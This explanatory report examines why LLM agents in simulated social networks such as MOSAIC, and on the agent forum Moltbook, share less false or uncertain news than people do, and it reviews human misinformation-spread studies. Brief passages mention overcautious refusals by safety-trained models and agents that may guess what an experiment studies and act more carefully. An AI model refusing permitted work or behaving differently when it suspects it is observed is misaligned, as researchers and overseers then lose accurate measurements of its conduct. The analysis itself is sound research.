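# Why language-model agents may share less uncertain content than people

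## What happens when a language-model agent decides whether to share a post?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is such a model connected to software that lets it choose actions, such as liking or sharing a post. In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) filled a simulated social network with these agents and found that the agents mostly passed over false news, although earlier studies had found that people spread falsehood faster than truth. They suggested, but did not test, that agents may share only what they are confident of, and that the training that makes commercial models safe and helpful may also make them hold back. Either cause would produce a conservative sharing default, which is a tendency to pass over content that might be false even when not instructed to.

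### One decision, step by step

Suppose someone in the invented town of Millbrook posts, "Tests found lead in the water at our primary schools, and the council is keeping quiet," and an account run by an LLM agent follows that person. The prompts that Liu and colleagues published show what would happen next in MOSAIC.

The software first assembles a feed. By default, it takes up to 15 posts from accounts the agent follows and 10 from other accounts, favours newer posts, and shows each post with its counts of likes, comments and shares. It then writes the prompt, which is all the text the model will read before it answers. The prompt has a persona near the top, which describes the person the agent has to act as, such as a 38-year-old teacher with two children. The persona is followed by the agent's memories, the feed, and some "reflections", which are short summaries the model wrote earlier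 about its own activity.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software selects which memories to include in the prompt. MOSAIC multiplies a memory's importance by a decay factor and keeps the memory if the result is at least 0.3. Importance starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 for each keyword such as "angry" or "learned". The decay factor starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a day. A memory with no keywords therefore falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 after four days and then drops out, unless the agent has used it in the meantime. If the teacher agent had an angry exchange about the water supply a week ago, the prompt will probably not mention it.

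The agent is then given a list of permitted actions. In MOSAIC's condition without fact-checking, it may like, share, comment (in up to 250 characters) or ignore. The survey *From Individual to Society* (2024) classes such a fixed menu as a closed domain, in contrast to simulations where agents act through open conversation. MOSAIC's prompt for this condition also invites the agent to share information that seems "surprising or novel", a description that fits the lead post. The prompt in *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulator of X and Reddit for up to a million agents, instead discourages sharing. Its menu of 21 actions includes "do_nothing", with the explanation that most of the time "you just don't feel like reposting". An agent that passes over the lead post in OASIS may be following that line. Passing over the post in MOSAIC is more interesting, because the agent would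 be doing so despite an invitation to share.

The model responds to the whole feed at once with a structured list of actions, such as "like post 12, share post 7". Any post missing from the list is not shared. Researchers use "abstention" to mean choosing not to answer or act when that option is offered. Choosing "ignore" is an example, but agents rarely do it. In a separate MOSAIC run with more available actions, they chose it 9 times in about 4,600 actions. When agents pass over a post, they nearly always just leave it off the list, so they give no reason for passing over it even if the prompt asks for a reason for each action.

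The agent's decision also depends partly on chance. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature can make the likeliest pieces more or less likely to be picked; Liu and colleagues set it to 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. An agent given the same prompt a hundred times might share the post thirty times, so it makes more sense to speak of its rate of sharing than of its decision.

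If the agent shares the lead post, the software records the action, raises the share count, stores a new memory and adds the post to the prompts of the agent's followers. The steps then begin again for them. A cascade is the chain of reshares that starts from one post, and small differences in the sharing rate have large effects on its size. Suppose each agent has ten followers who have not yet seen the post. If 8% of them share it, each share leads to 0.8 more on average, and the cascade dies out after about five shares in total. At 12%, each share leads to 1.2 more, and the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of new readers.

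Some simulators reverse the order and have the model choose an action before it sees any content. *Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) has the model pick from a list of actions. If it picks "share", the software finds a news item that another agent has posted, and the model writes a comment to go with it in a new thread. The lead post could spread widely this way without any model having weighed whether to share it, so share counts from this design are poor evidence of how cautious the models are.

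### False, unverified and sensational content

The lead post is alarming, and a reader cannot tell on the spot whether it is true, but neither fact makes it false. Researchers usually define misinformation as content that fact-checkers have judged false or misleading, whatever the author intended. Content is unverified if the reader cannot establish whether it is true when deciding whether to share it. Sensational content provokes surprise, alarm or outrage.

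Other posts from Millbrook show that these properties can vary independently. "The council tests the water every Tuesday" is false if the council tests on Thursdays, but it alarms nobody, and a resident can check it on the council's website. "The council will discuss new pipes in a closed meeting tonight" is just as dull and may well be true, but an outsider can't check it. If a laboratory publishes results confirming that there is lead in the water, the original post becomes true and easy to verify but stays just as sensational.

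Whether a claim is unverified depends on the reader, and for a model it depends on the training data and whether the model can search the web. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide to language models for researchers, gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with training data that ended in September 2024. Without a search tool, that model could not check any news from the months in between, true or false. MOSAIC's automated fact-checker allows for such cases by returning a verdict of true, false or unverified. Its instructions reserve "unverified" for claims that it is unsure of or that lie outside its knowledge.

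Liu and colleagues describe their agents as unlikely to spread "unverified or misleading posts", a wider claim than their sharing experiment tested, since it compared only false news with true news. One agent might share only what it is confident of, while another might share anything except hoaxes it recognises. The first would not share the lead post, whether or not there is lead in the water, but the second would. If a test consists of familiar hoaxes and well-established true stories, however, both agents will share more of the true items and score well on sharing discernment, the rate of sharing true items minus the rate of sharing false ones. Only items that the model is uncertain about can distinguish the two agents.

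### Other reasons why a post goes unshared

An agent can decline to share a post only if it saw the post and was able to share it. Often, an agent that didn't share a post never had that choice. The platform may not have shown it the post. In OASIS, a recommendation system picks what each agent sees, and MOSAIC logs exposures so that researchers can check what each agent saw.

Even a post in the feed may get no real consideration. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 40-post feeds to 13,835 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent handled its whole feed in a single call. In the control group, 70% of all engagements fell on the first three positions, so a lead post in thirtieth place would have had little chance of engagement, however the model judged its contents. Li and colleagues started with 15,000 agents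 but excluded the 1,165 that took no action in any of 20 rounds. This may do little harm in their comparison of ways to promote news, but it would remove the most restrained agents from a study of restraint.

A model may also refuse to respond, producing an apology or a statement that it cannot take part instead of the expected action. This differs from declining to share, which is an ordinary way of doing the task. Barolo lists overly cautious refusals among the side effects of safety training, and says they occur when the model matches a legitimate request to a pattern it has learned to avoid. Rossetti and colleagues forbid refusals in their role-play instructions ("DO NOT refuse to generate a response"), but an agent under those instructions can still answer NO when asked in the next prompt whether it likes a post. Software that counts only valid actions would record no share whether the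 agent refused to respond or declined to share.

Flagging goes further than declining to share, because the agent reports the post to the platform as misleading or harmful. An agent can flag a post only if its menu of actions includes that option. In the MOSAIC run with the wider menu, flags made up about a quarter of all actions. The menu for the condition without fact-checking has no flag option, so an agent that took the lead post for a hoax could only leave it alone or write a sceptical comment, which would count as engagement.

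### What training and confidence mean here

Both proposed causes concern properties the model has before it receives the prompt. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. Given the teacher's feed, a base model might well continue it with invented posts, because it treats instructions as text to complete. As Barolo notes, it also reproduces the patterns in its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation.

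Post-training teaches the base model to follow instructions, be helpful and avoid harm. It starts with demonstrations, which pair an instruction with a good answer; InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from roughly 13,000 of them. People then rank several answers to the same prompt, a separate network learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that answers the network scores highly become more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline or avoid harmful output. These steps change how likely the model is to produce different outputs, without adding an explicit rule about sharing posts. How far changes learned from conversations with users carry over to choosing from a menu of actions that includes "share" is an open question.

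Confidence is a model's estimate of the probability that a claim is correct, and researchers can measure it in two ways. They can ask "Did the school water in Millbrook fail a lead test, yes or no?" and look up the probability the model assigns to "yes". Or they can ask the model to state its confidence in words. The probability might be 0.55 while the stated figure is 80%, and neither is necessarily accurate. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it assigns 70% confidence are true.

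If confidence governs sharing, each agent has a sharing threshold, the confidence at which it is as likely to share a post as not. An agent with a threshold of 0.7 usually won't share the lead claim if its confidence in that claim is 0.55. MOSAIC's fact-checker had to give a confidence score from 0 to 1. The prompt for the agents that decided whether to share posts didn't ask for one, so we can't tell from their answers how confident they were in the posts they didn't share.

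### Stand-ins for people, and agents acting as themselves

In all the simulations so far, agents stand in for people. The researcher wants to know what a 38-year-old teacher would do with the lead post. If real teachers would share it, an agent that declines imitates them inaccurately. For much the same reason, Barolo doubts that post-trained models are good stand-ins. In simulated debates, these models often reach consensus, while real platforms stay polarised.

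Elsewhere, agents act as themselves. The main example here is Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened to AI agents in January 2026. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that owners configure through text files. One file, SOUL.md, describes a personality, and another, AGENTS.md, sets rules of operation. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) explains that a third, HEARTBEAT.md, lists tasks the agent checks at intervals without waiting for its user. None of the files has to state what content the agent prefers, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), so there may be nothing that corresponds to the teacher's interests. Many of these agents have other work as assistants or coding tools, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes their posting as a discretionary side activity.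 An agent there can help the lead post spread by upvoting it or writing a post of its own, but doing neither would not be a failure to imitate a person.

A result from one setting may not hold in the other. A persona may lead a model to share what it would not share under its own name, and an owner's files may make it share more or less. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Two of the agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in their SOUL.md files. The agent told to speak rarely wrote an average of 9 words per contribution, while the one told to be an explainer wrote an average of 261. The study did not measure the sharing of false content, but a file that has this much effect on how much an agent writes could plausibly also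 affect how readily it shares posts.

Live platforms also give researchers less control over who is acting. Moltbook does not verify that its accounts are autonomous, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) acknowledges that an outside observer cannot tell whether an agent is acting alone, following human direction or is really a person typing. If the lead post spread widely there, some of the accounts sharing it might be people.

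## Do people really spread falsehood further than truth?

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) found that falsehood spread further than truth on Twitter (now X) between 2006 and 2017. This is the best-known part of the human baseline that Liu and colleagues compared their agents with. They overstate the evidence when they write that studies of people have "consistently demonstrated" this pattern, because misinformation on Facebook in 2020 spread more slowly than other content. The Twitter result also describes what happened to posts, which makes it hard to infer what a typical user does with a false one.

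### What the Twitter study found

Vosoughi and colleagues used the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, which agreed with one another 95 to 98% of the time. They searched Twitter for replies that linked to one of these sites, then collected all the retweets of the post that each reply answered. This gave them about 126,000 cascades, in which some 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times. They counted any claim as news, whoever made it, so the lead post from Millbrook would have qualified if a fact-checker had looked into it.

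True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. These figures include only people who took part in a cascade, because the data did not show who only read a post. The gap was widest for political news.

The accounts involved don't explain the difference. People who spread false news had fewer followers and had been on Twitter for less time than people who spread true news. After adjusting for such characteristics of the original poster, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a falsehood was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true claim. Bots don't explain the difference either, because they sped up true and false news about equally. The researchers found this by running the analysis with and without the accounts that a detection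 program classed as bots. Bots in those years did not run on large language models.

The remaining possible explanation was the rumours' content. To measure novelty, the researchers compared the rumours that about 5,000 users had retweeted with a sample of the tweets those users had been exposed to in the previous 60 days. They used a statistical model to represent each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics, and found that false rumours differed more from the earlier tweets than true ones did. Replies to false rumours also contained more words associated with surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. Vosoughi and colleagues do not claim that novelty causes retweets, but if it does, the MOSAIC result is more puzzling, because MOSAIC's prompt encouraged agents to share novel information.

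### Larger cascades with the same shape

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false news spread deeper (through longer chains of retweets) and more broadly (with more people at the same distance from the original post). But larger cascades are usually both deeper and broader, so these may not be separate findings. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared samples of true and false cascades with identical sizes and found that the differences in shape disappeared. Differences between cascades of videos, images, news and petitions persisted after the same matching, so the method can detect a real difference in how things spread.

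False cascades do still grow larger. In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains why this points to a single cause. In standard epidemic models, R0 is the average number of people each infected person infects. Raising R0 makes large outbreaks more likely, but it doesn't change how likely each shape is among outbreaks of the same size. For example, a four-person outbreak always takes three infections and four recoveries. R0 affects how likely those events are but not their order, which determines the shape. The Twitter data are therefore what we would expect if true and false news spread in the same way but people passed on false news more often.

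People need not share false posts much more often than true ones for falsehood to spread much further. Suppose each share of a true post leads to 0.5 further shares on average, and each share of a false post leads to 70% more, or 0.85. The average true cascade then contains 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 posts, counting the original, and the average false one contains 1/(1 − 0.85), or nearly 7. Likewise, if agents are only slightly more hesitant to share false posts than true ones, the totals for a whole simulation can make them look far more cautious than they are.

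In *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022), Pröllochs and Feuerriegel analysed individual retweets instead of whole cascades. Falsehood was still associated with more retweets when they held cascade size fixed, and the advantage was greater further down the chain. Cascade size may therefore not fully explain the difference between true and false rumours.

The exact figures for depth are less reliable than those for size. Twitter attributes every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who retweeted from whom. Vosoughi and colleagues inferred this from follower lists and timing. In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues rebuilt some 40,000 of the same cascades under nine other sets of assumptions. For cascades of more than about 100 people, the rebuilt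 versions shared less than a fifth of their links with the originals. Size doesn't have this problem, because counting the people who retweeted a post doesn't require guessing where they saw it.

DeVerna and colleagues also had to exclude 84,221 cascades, about two-thirds of the total, because they contained no retweets. The contrast between truth and falsehood therefore comes from the minority of posts that spread.

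### The choice of stories and platforms

The true stories in the Twitter data had all been fact-checked, which means somebody had doubted them. They may spread differently from ordinary news that nobody thinks to check, such as a report on which day a town council tests its water.

Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ran a rumour-detection program on 3 million English-language tweets from 2016 and had three students investigate what it found, leaving out anything the fact-checking organisations had covered. Working separately, the students agreed on 90% of 13,240 cascades. The results were nearly identical to those of the main study, which is good evidence that the fact-checkers' choices did not create the pattern. But because the program was built to find rumours, it would also miss most ordinary news.

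A different way of choosing posts can reverse the result. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, studied 15,256 tweets that volunteers had assessed in Birdwatch, the pilot for what is now Community Notes. Tweets that the volunteers called misleading received an estimated 36.62% fewer retweets than those they called not misleading, after adjustment for followers and other characteristics of the account. But the volunteers called only 872 of the tweets not misleading. People rarely write notes defending a tweet, and the tweets they do defend are probably prominent ones. The volunteers also favoured large accounts, which had on average about 40 times as many followers as the accounts in the 2018 data. Drolsbach and Pröllochs do not claim that their sample is more representative than the earlier one, and we may not know how a random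 sample of falsehoods would spread.

In the largest study, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) analysed every Facebook post by US adults that was shared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021, about a billion in all. They counted a post as misinformation if third-party fact-checkers had labelled it false, according to Northeastern University, where Lazer works. Misinformation spread more slowly than other content and moved through long chains of individual users. Other content spread mainly through Pages, the accounts that celebrities and news outlets use to reach an unlimited number of followers.

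Facebook's rules probably produced much of this. Pages lost visibility after two misinformation "strikes" within 90 days, and Groups after three, but the policy did not target individual users in the same way. The spread of misinformation also fell sharply when Facebook tightened its moderation around the election. The study, which Meta employees co-wrote, therefore can't show how far false posts would have spread if Facebook had not intervened. MOSAIC's condition without fact-checking has no such penalties, so Twitter is the fairer comparison.

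### Why people share what they doubt

If people share false news more often, it may be because they believe it or because they aren't thinking about whether it is true. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They say people are fairly good at telling true from false when asked, but care more about other things, such as the reactions they will get, when deciding whether to share something.

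In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhang, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy based on this idea. They showed news claims to 1,668 people recruited online and asked whether they would share each one. Some participants first had to say whether the claim was accurate, and others also had to explain why. Both requests reduced the sharing of false claims and, to a lesser extent, true ones.

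The extra effort could explain why people shared less of everything, but not why they cut back more on false claims. That larger drop supports the inattention account, since people who preferred falsehood would have no reason to share less of it when reminded of accuracy. The main weakness is that participants only said what they would share. Researchers have since also tried accuracy prompts on simulated people.

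Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also point out a problem with measuring such effects by sharing discernment. Suppose a person shares 20% of the true posts they see and 10% of the false ones. If a prompt lowers these rates to 15% and 5%, discernment stays at 10 percentage points. Yet if the person sees equal numbers of true and false posts, the false portion of what they share falls from a third to a quarter. The problem is worse for agents that share very little. An agent that shares 2% of true posts and no false ones has a discernment of only 2 points.

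Evidence from real sharing supports this. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) followed 237,677 cascades on X and estimated that showing users a community note reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62.0% on average. Some users may have worried more about embarrassment than about being wrong, but seeing the note still changed what they did. The notes often came too late to affect the early stage when posts spread fastest.

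When a rumour first spreads, there may be no verdict on it yet. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe a study by Zubiaga and colleagues, who found that early tweets supporting a still unverified rumour attracted the most retweets. Once someone had debunked a rumour, users made less effort to pass on the correction. So some of what researchers later count as sharing false news was sharing unverified news at the time. An agent that shares only what it is confident of would differ most from people on such posts.

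Emotion gives people a reason to share a claim before they know whether it is true. *Divergent Emotional Patterns in Disinformation on Social Media?* (2025) reports that McLoughlin and colleagues (2024) identified outrage as a key emotion in the spread of misinformation on X. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel found more words of disgust, fear and surprise in false rumours than in true ones (*Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*). A parent in Millbrook might share the post about lead out of anger at the council's silence, or to make the council respond, without having decided whether the water is contaminated.

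Others may share false news to connect with people. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) compares sharing news with gossip, which people pass on for social reasons and not mainly because they have judged it to be true. The paper doesn't measure these motives, but its argument fits the inattention account. The ease of sharing fits too, since people can retweet a post with one click, out of habit and without reading it.

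*Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) reports that the misleading posts that spread most tended to be easy to believe and not especially harmful. The study used posts from Birdwatch, so it has the same selection problem as the work of Drolsbach and Pröllochs, but it suggests that plausibility matters to people even when they aren't thinking mainly about accuracy.

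### What ranking systems add

People can share only what they see, and on most platforms an algorithm decides much of that. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, examined the ranking rule that X published in 2023. For each post, X predicts how likely the user is to reply to, retweet or like it, and multiplies these probabilities by 13.5, 1 and 0.5 respectively. It then adds the results, along with terms for other reactions, and places posts with higher totals higher in the feed.

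Suppose X predicts a 5% chance that a user will reply to the lead post, a 30% chance of a retweet and a 40% chance of a like. These add 0.675 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.175 to the post's score. A council report on replacing the pipes has chances of 8%, 5% and 9% for the same three actions, and gets 1.08 + 0.05 + 0.045, which is also 1.175. Quick reactions can make up for fewer replies, and Li and Gao argue that this favours misinformation.

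Li and Gao tested the idea on tweets about the 2024 US election, using the reputation of the linked website as a stand-in for accuracy. Among tweets with the same total engagement, those linking to low-credibility sites averaged 3.7 retweets and 1.6 replies, compared with 3.2 and 2.1 for those linking to high-credibility sites. They then simulated X's ranking and held back posts that were unlikely to attract replies or quotes, which cut the low-credibility tweets' share of all exposure by about 8%.

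That effect is modest and leaves most of the human baseline unexplained. Twitter made its algorithmic feed the default for all users only in 2016, near the end of the period that Vosoughi and colleagues studied. On X in 2024, tweets linking to low-credibility sites received, on average, about a third as many impressions as tweets linking to high-credibility ones.

### From cascades to individual people

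The remaining difficulty is that a few people can account for most of the sharing. The spread of misinformation on Facebook depended on a small number of active users. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) notes that Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern on Twitter, where a small minority of highly active users shared the fake election stories. This can be true even though Vosoughi and colleagues found that people who spread false news were less active than people who spread true news. They compared everyone who took part in a cascade, whether once or a thousand times, and the typical participant can be fairly inactive even if a handful of very busy accounts do most of the sharing.

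Suppose 1,000 people each see ten true posts and ten false ones. Of these people, 980 share 2% of the true posts and 1% of the false ones, which produces 196 true shares and 98 false ones. The other 20 share 10% of the true posts and 80% of the false ones, which adds 20 true shares and 160 false ones. In total, false posts are shared 258 times and true posts 216 times, even though 98% of the people share true posts at twice the rate of false ones.

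The human baseline is therefore a pattern in cascades, produced partly by an active minority of users and partly by the platform's ranking and moderation. It does not show that each person prefers falsehood. An agent that shares more true news than false may be behaving much as most people do. If a simulation contained only the 980 people and every agent imitated its person perfectly, true news would still be shared twice as often as false.

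## What did the simulation behind the claim find?

When Liu and colleagues ran MOSAIC without fact-checking, their agents shared true news posts 153 times and false ones 4 times. There were nine true posts for every false one, so per post, the agents shared true news about four times as often as false news. Most of the evidence for that difference comes from one model, GPT-4o.

### How the experiment worked

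The simulation began with 50 agents and ran for 40 steps. About one in ten news posts was false. The false posts came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability and tracks false claims, and the rest from mainstream outlets. Liu and colleagues ran the simulation with three models in turn: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

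They also compared four moderation settings: no fact-checking, an automated third-party fact-checker, fact-checking by the agents themselves, and both kinds of fact-checking together. The agents' fact-checking worked much like Community Notes on X, which relies on volunteers. The setting without fact-checking is the most informative about the agents, because any restraint there had to come from them.

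The agents in a run had different personas but the same model. If GPT-4o can identify a claim as a hoax, it can do so whether it is playing a teacher or a plumber. A run is therefore more like asking one well-read actor to play 50 parts than polling 50 people. Adding more agents would not make the result much more general, but testing more models and more false posts would.

### Shares per post

The table shows the counts for the setting without fact-checking. The rates per 100 posts and the probabilities further down were calculated for this report from the counts Liu and colleagues published.

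| Model | True posts | Times shared | Per 100 posts | False posts | Times shared | Per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 450 | 84 | 18.7 | 50 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 378 | 55 | 14.6 | 42 | 2 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 378 | 14 | 3.7 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 1,206 | 153 | 12.7 | 134 | 4 | 3.0 |

GPT-4o's agents shared true posts at less than 5 times the rate of false ones, although they shared 42 times as many true posts in total. For Claude's agents, the rate was about 3 times as high for true posts. DeepSeek's agents shared only 14 posts, none of them false. Agents indifferent to truth would have shared one or two false posts among 14, so zero doesn't show that DeepSeek's agents were more cautious than the others.

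Shares per post exaggerate differences in willingness to share, because reshares can themselves be reshared. The effect is small here because the agents shared so little. If each copy of a post leads to R further shares on average, the post collects R/(1 − R) shares in total, not counting the original. For GPT-4o's true posts that total is 0.187, so R is about 0.157. For its false posts the total is 0.04, so R is about 0.038. The ratio between the two values of R is 4.1, not much below the 4.7 ratio between the totals. Unless the agents initially saw false posts much less often, GPT-4o was several times less willing to share them in this run.

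The low sharing rates for true posts matter as much as the gap. If each of the original 50 agents acted at every step, they had 2,000 turns in total. GPT-4o's agents shared 86 posts, or at most one for every 23 turns, and DeepSeek's agents shared at most one for every 143. An explanation that covers only false news would miss most of the posts the agents did not share, which were ordinary reporting by mainstream outlets.

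### Could the difference be chance?

Four of the 157 shares were of false posts. If the agents had shared true and false posts at equal rates, we would expect about 16. For GPT-4o, which made 86 of the shares, the chance of sharing two or fewer false posts would be about 0.65% if each share independently had a 10% chance of being of a false post.

To show that agents reverse the human pattern, researchers have to rule out that agents share true and false posts at equal rates. Showing only that agents differ from people takes less evidence, because people on Twitter were an estimated 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true claim. If agents did the same, each share would have about a 16% chance (1.7/(9 + 1.7)) of being of a false post. The table below gives the chance of so few false shares under each assumption.

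| Model | If agents shared both equally | If agents leaned towards falsehood as Twitter users did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.005% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 9% |

On these figures, GPT-4o's agents were clearly more reluctant to share false posts, and Claude's probably were too. DeepSeek's result doesn't establish such reluctance, and it is only weak evidence against a human-like tendency to favour false posts.

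But all of these probabilities are too small, because shares are not independent. Each share exposes more agents to a post, so shares tend to concentrate on a few posts. Suppose GPT-4o's 84 shares of true news were spread evenly over 21 posts, and both of its shares of false news were of one post. Then 22 posts were shared, one of them false. If true and false posts were equally likely to be shared, we would expect about two false posts among the 22, and the chance of one or none would be about 34%. The totals don't show how the shares were actually distributed, so the result could be anything from striking to ordinary.

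The totals from a single run could also be unusual, because agents choose partly at random and an early share can change what follows. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different fake-news simulation in which an average of 56.1% of agents, plus or minus 32 points, came to believe the story. Simulations this variable need many repetitions before a difference of a few dozen shares means much. MOSAIC's result is more credible because all three models leaned the same way.

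### What the researchers think happened

Liu and colleagues propose confidence and training as the two possible causes of this restraint. They also guess that, more generally, agents disengage when they are uncertain about what they are reading.

The researchers did not measure the confidence of the agents that decided what to share, and they did not run a base model. The experiment therefore can't show that the agents doubted the posts they passed over, or that they would have shared more before post-training. The researchers proposed both explanations to fit a result they had already seen, so both are hypotheses.

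The two explanations could both be true, since post-training may be what teaches a model not to share posts it is unsure of. But they predict different behaviour for some posts. For example, the claim that the Millbrook council will discuss new pipes in a closed meeting tonight is harmless, but an outsider can't check it. An agent that shares only what it is confident of should not share the claim, whereas training to avoid harm gives an agent little reason to hold it back. If a laboratory has published results confirming lead in the school water, an agent that has seen them can be confident in the alarming post, but one trained to be wary of frightening people about children's health might still not share it. MOSAIC's news posts weren't separated into these kinds, so its totals don't support one explanation over the other.

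If the disengagement guess is right, an agent would neither like a doubtful post nor comment on it, whereas an agent that only has a high bar for sharing might still like the post or comment to ask where the test results are. Liu and colleagues found that moderation increased engagement, which would fit the guess if fact-checking settled the agents' doubts and made them readier to take part. However, in one of the moderated runs, GPT-4o's agents became much more willing to share false posts, which is hard to explain this way.

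Differences between the models are equally hard to interpret. With the same number of posts available, DeepSeek's agents shared about a quarter as many true ones as Claude's did. DeepSeek-V3 may have been less sure of the news, been trained to be more reserved, or interpreted the list of permitted actions differently. These numbers are consistent with either of the researchers' explanations, and also with neither being correct.

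### The invitation to share surprising news

The agents rarely shared false posts, even though the prompt for the setting without fact-checking invited them to share surprising or novel information. If that invitation had any effect, it should have increased the sharing of false posts, which were more novel than true ones on Twitter.

This matters because prompts often produce the behaviour that researchers then report. In a version of their study completed in 2026, Zhou and colleagues audited 576 simulations with LLM agents by asking six language models to judge whether the prompts steered agents towards the expected behaviour. On average, the models found no such steering in 49.4% of all the simulations, but in only 40.4% of those about information diffusion and misinformation. The second figure is rough, since GPT-5.6 found no steering in 19.2% of that group and Gemini 3.7 Flash found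 none in 61.5%.

By their test, an instruction is improper if the simulation would still run without it but the reported effect would probably vanish. MOSAIC's simulation would run without the line about novelty, but there is no reason to think that agents would then share more falsehood. If the line affected the gap between true and false posts, it probably narrowed it.

Zhou and colleagues also reran another group's simulation, in which two agents start with a piece of fake news and the others decide, after talking to one another, whether to believe it. The original prompt told agents to demonstrate confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. When they removed that instruction, the average proportion of believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. Agents given the instruction repeated it in their reasoning and endorsed the story, while those without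 it often asked for "independent verification" and drew more on what the model had learned in training.

This supports the idea that caution is a property of LLM agents rather than a quirk of MOSAIC, but the support is limited. The agents were reporting beliefs, not sharing posts, and the rerun seeded only fake news, so an agent that doubted everything would have looked just as discerning. The scepticism was also strongest for scientific claims that the model could refute from general knowledge. Agents in nearly every simulation had entirely rejected one such claim, about hurricanes at the equator, within five rounds. They were rejecting a recognisably false claim rather than holding back from an uncertain one.

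Agents may also behave well because they can tell what the researchers are studying. When Zhou and colleagues gave six models the prompts from published simulations and asked what each experiment was about, the models were right 65.2% of the time overall and about 73% for simulations of information diffusion. People who guess that an experiment is about fake news might be more careful than usual, and a model might imitate that. MOSAIC's prompt for the unmoderated setting gives fewer clues than many, since it doesn't let agents flag posts. But agents may still guess the topic because one in ten items in the feed is a well-known falsehood.

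### When the agents did share false news

GPT-4o's agents shared false posts 31 times in the setting with a third-party fact-checker, compared with twice when there was no fact-checking. Early in the run with the fact-checker, false posts also drew more interaction than true ones.

If this run also contained 50 false posts, the agents shared them more than three times as often as GPT-4o's agents shared true news in the unmoderated run. At that true-news rate, 50 posts would have been shared about 9 times. Whatever held the agents back in the unmoderated run was much weaker in this one.

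The prompt for this setting never mentions fact-checking, so it didn't tell the agents that they could relax because others were checking the facts. Most of the 31 shares may instead have come from a single false post that caught on early. That would make them largely the result of one accident, but it would still mean that GPT-4o's agents didn't reliably stop a false post from spreading once it had started.

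The prompt wording is the other possible explanation. Liu and colleagues used different prompts in different settings, so a change in sharing could come from the fact-checker, the prompt or both. They could have separated the two by using one prompt throughout and switching only the fact-checker on and off. Without that test, comparing the settings shows little about what moderation does to agents. But if a change of prompt was enough to take GPT-4o from 2 shares to 31, its caution in the unmoderated setting depended on how the researchers had worded the task. Agents could still have a conservative sharing default in that case, but it would be weak.

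False posts led early in that run. If they fell behind later because of the fact-checker's verdicts, then the moderation system caused the restraint at the end. Liu and colleagues conclude that moderation reduced the spread of non-factual content while increasing engagement. GPT-4o's count of shares under third-party fact-checking doesn't fit the claim of reduced spread, although such counts can rise simply because agents are sharing more of everything. The balance between true and false news matters more than the count, and it can be better over the whole run even if false posts lead briefly at the start.

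The unmoderated setting is still the better guide to what agents do by default, and the agents there were cautious. But the 2 shares in that setting and the 31 in the other both came from GPT-4o playing similar roles, under prompts that somebody had to write, so it would be wrong to call the 2 the model's natural behaviour and the 31 an anomaly.

### Were the false posts easy to spot?

MOSAIC's true and false posts differed in source, style and date as well as truth. Agents could use the source, style or date to tell them apart without weighing how likely the claim was. In an ideal experiment, the posts would differ only in their truth.

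The date of a false claim may matter most. If the claim was circulating before developers collected a model's training data, the data may include both the claim and articles debunking it. The model can then recognise the claim, as a reader of fact-checking sites would. People who shared an early rumour on Twitter often had no fact-check to consult. If GPT-4o's training data included the fact-checks, its agents had an easier task than those people did.

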